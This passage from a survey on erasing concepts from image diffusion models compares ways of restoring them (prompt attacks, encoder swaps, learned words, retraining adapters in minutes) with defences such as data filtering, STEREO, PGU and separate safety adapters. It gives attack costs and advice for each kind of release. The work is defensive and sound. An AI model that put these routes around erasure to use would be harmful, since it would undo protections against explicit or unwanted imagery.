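| Learn a word embedding | The weights and example images | No comparable timing | Gives a reusable word in a small file |
| Retrain the denoiser | The weights and, usually, example images | About 4 to 15 minutes in total | Gives a reusable model or adapter |

Polowczyk and colleagues measured UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt attack, on models with parachutes erased. With ESD, the attack took 10.15 minutes per image. Retraining takes about 15 minutes to train an adapter, after which they needed only 0.1 minutes per image. Making $n$ images therefore takes $10.15n$ minutes with the prompt attack and about $15+0.1n$ minutes with retraining, so retraining is quicker for two or more images, although the two methods don't succeed equally often.

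An attacker can use the easiest route that works, so blocking that route raises the effort required only to that of the next easiest. Erasing the concept inside the denoiser stops an encoder swap, but an attacker can still retrain the model in a few minutes.

Sharing the result also reduces the effort per person. If 1,000 people download an adapter that took 15 minutes to train, that is less than a second of training time each. The first attacker also needs some skill and suitable images, but the others need only to find and load a file. The defence may still put off someone who acts on impulse or doesn't know that such files exist, which is a real benefit, though the studies don't measure how many people it would stop.

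The defence lowers quality for everyone who uses the model, and STEREO lost especially much accuracy on unrelated concepts. The main comparisons by Liu and Zhang and by Polowczyk and colleagues don't include STEREO, so it may make retraining harder than it was in their results. Until someone tests this, STEREO's extra damage is hard to justify in a release whose main threat is retraining. A milder edit can handle plain requests with much less damage.

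Poor image quality can also weaken the defence by giving users a good reason to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on harmless images improved FID for all eleven methods in SPQR, but some users who do this may accidentally bring the concept back.

### Removing the concept from the training data

A developer training a new model can leave images of the concept out of the data. According to *HOSE* (2026), the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this by removing explicit or unsafe images and their captions. HOSE classes data filtering as a surface-level measure, along with prompt filters and safety checkers. But users can simply delete a safety checker, whereas to add a concept missing from the training data, they have to train the model on their own examples.

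Filtering is imperfect. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced about half as many images with nudity as version 1.4, and erasing nudity from version 1.4 with ESD-u worked better. The filter may have missed some explicit images, and a model can also combine parts it learned from other pictures. *eval-unlearn* (2026) cites this ability to combine concepts as a reason retraining on curated data often fails, and also criticizes the expense. Expense is a strong objection to retraining an existing model, but a developer about to train a new one must pay for training anyway, so the only extra cost is the filter.

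Those tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't show which model would be harder to retrain. Pan, Gao and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* that malicious fine-tuning can defeat both erasure and data cleaning. Filtering should have an advantage when a concept is broad and hard to assemble from familiar parts, because a few examples can't replace thousands of missing images. The advantage is probably small for one cartoon character or one person's face, because DreamBooth was designed to teach a model that kind of subject.

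People value open models partly because they can train them on a new pet, product or drawing style, but the same training can restore an erased concept. Liu and Zhang call this the personalisation–erasure paradox. A model that nobody could retrain would be safer, but it would lose one of the main advantages of releasing the weights.

### Training a model to resist later fine-tuning

Several recent methods try to make an erasure survive later training while still allowing some useful changes. One of the earlier ones is *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024). As Aladawi and colleagues describe it, the defender simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, so that an attempt to relearn the erased concept also destroys the model's knowledge of related harmless concepts. They object that legitimate training on a similar subject can trigger the same damage.

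Their own method, Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU), adds a short stage after an ordinary erasure. For golf balls, the defender runs the model on similar-looking things, such as ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs, and records the main directions of the inputs to each layer. Let $P$ be the projection onto those directions. The defender then continues training, but replaces each layer's gradient $g$ with

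$$g_\perp=g-gP.$$

For any input $r$ in the recorded directions, $Pr=r$, so $g_\perp r=0$ and the update leaves the layer's output for $r$ unchanged. This constrains only the defender's own training, because someone who downloads the model can train it without the projection. It therefore doesn't guarantee, as Aladawi and colleagues say it does, that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. Experiments are needed to show whether PGU helps.

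They tested both methods on ESD-u models, again fine-tuning on images of other subjects. The table shows the highest rate at which a classifier recognised the erased concept during fine-tuning. They counted the concept as having returned if that rate was at least 30% and the CLIP score had also recovered.

| Measure | ESD-u alone | With PGU | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
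| Golf ball | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Time to add the protection | None | About 6 minutes | About 2 hours |

Each method outperformed the other on one of the two concepts. Aladawi and colleagues think this is because a style is spread through the network while an object is more concentrated, but two concepts are too few to establish that. PGU's result for Van Gogh is also only just below the threshold. Still, both methods greatly reduced the accidental return of concepts, and PGU took little compute to apply.

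The choice of similar subjects also mattered. When the researchers used tennis balls and footballs instead of things that look like golf balls, the concept returned at stage 2 rather than stage 4. PGU didn't help when the original erasure had failed. UCE had left golf balls recognisable in 80% of images, and the rate rose to 95% after fine-tuning, with or without PGU.

In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that leading unlearning methods largely lose their effect even when the model is later fine-tuned on entirely harmless data. They propose a more resilient method called ResAlign. *GIFT* (2025) aims to make models resistant to malicious fine-tuning while preserving safe concepts.

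A defender needs to know how much more compute an attacker would need when training on images of the erased concept. The tests of PGU don't measure this, because they use images of other subjects. A useful test would let the attacker choose the examples, the training method and the layers to train, and would report the successful attempt that used the least compute. It would include attempts that combine retraining with a prompt attack, since that combination worked well against SalUn and EraseDiff. If the protection raised the training time from ten minutes to an hour, it would make little practical difference once someone shared the retrained model. A rise to thousands of GPU-hours would rule out most individuals.

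### Choosing a defence for each kind of release

On a hosted service that accepts only text, a hardened encoder is a good choice, because customers can't swap it or retrain the denoiser. The main risk from retraining comes from the provider's own updates. Training only the denoiser leaves the encoder unchanged, but the denoiser may then respond differently to the encoder's output. The provider should therefore repeat the safety tests after every update, including updates that used only harmless images.

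Some services let customers upload learned words or adapters, or fine-tune a model through the provider's software. AdvUnlearn is much weaker against learned words than against prompts, so an edit such as STEREO suits these services better, which may justify its loss of quality. Adapters are a greater problem because they change how the denoiser behaves. The provider can test each adapter before accepting it and keep checking the images made with it.

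Inspecting customers' training images isn't enough to keep a fine-tuned model safe. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that fine-tuning through a company's service can weaken safety even when the data are harmless. It proposes storing the safety changes in a separate adapter, removing the adapter during fine-tuning and putting it back afterwards. Fine-tuning then can't damage the adapter, though the provider still has to check that the adapter works with the changed model. This suits a service, where the provider decides whether to put the adapter back, but a user running the model at home can leave it out.

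For a new open release, the developer should start by filtering the training data, so that there is no unfiltered original to restore. Erasure inside the denoiser can remove some of what the filter missed. If the developer relies on erasure, it must keep the unerased weights private, because anyone who obtained them would not need to retrain the model. Hardening only the encoder is a poor choice if the original encoder is public. Resistance to later fine-tuning is worth adding when it has few drawbacks, mainly to protect people who adapt the model for harmless purposes. None of these measures has been shown to stop someone who is willing to train on the missing concept, so a developer who considers that outcome unacceptable has reason not to release the weights.

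Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when a user fine-tunes a published model and unknowingly removes its protection. The developer can at least tell users which concepts it erased and which kinds of training bring them back. Without knowing what was erased, users would find it difficult to repeat the relevant tests.

If the original model is already public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, an attacker can download it. The erased copy is useful only to people who want the concept gone, such as a school or a company building a product for children. They mainly care about ordinary prompts, image quality and whether the concept returns after harmless fine-tuning. A light edit such as UCE may suit them better than a method that resists learned words, provided that it removes the concept.
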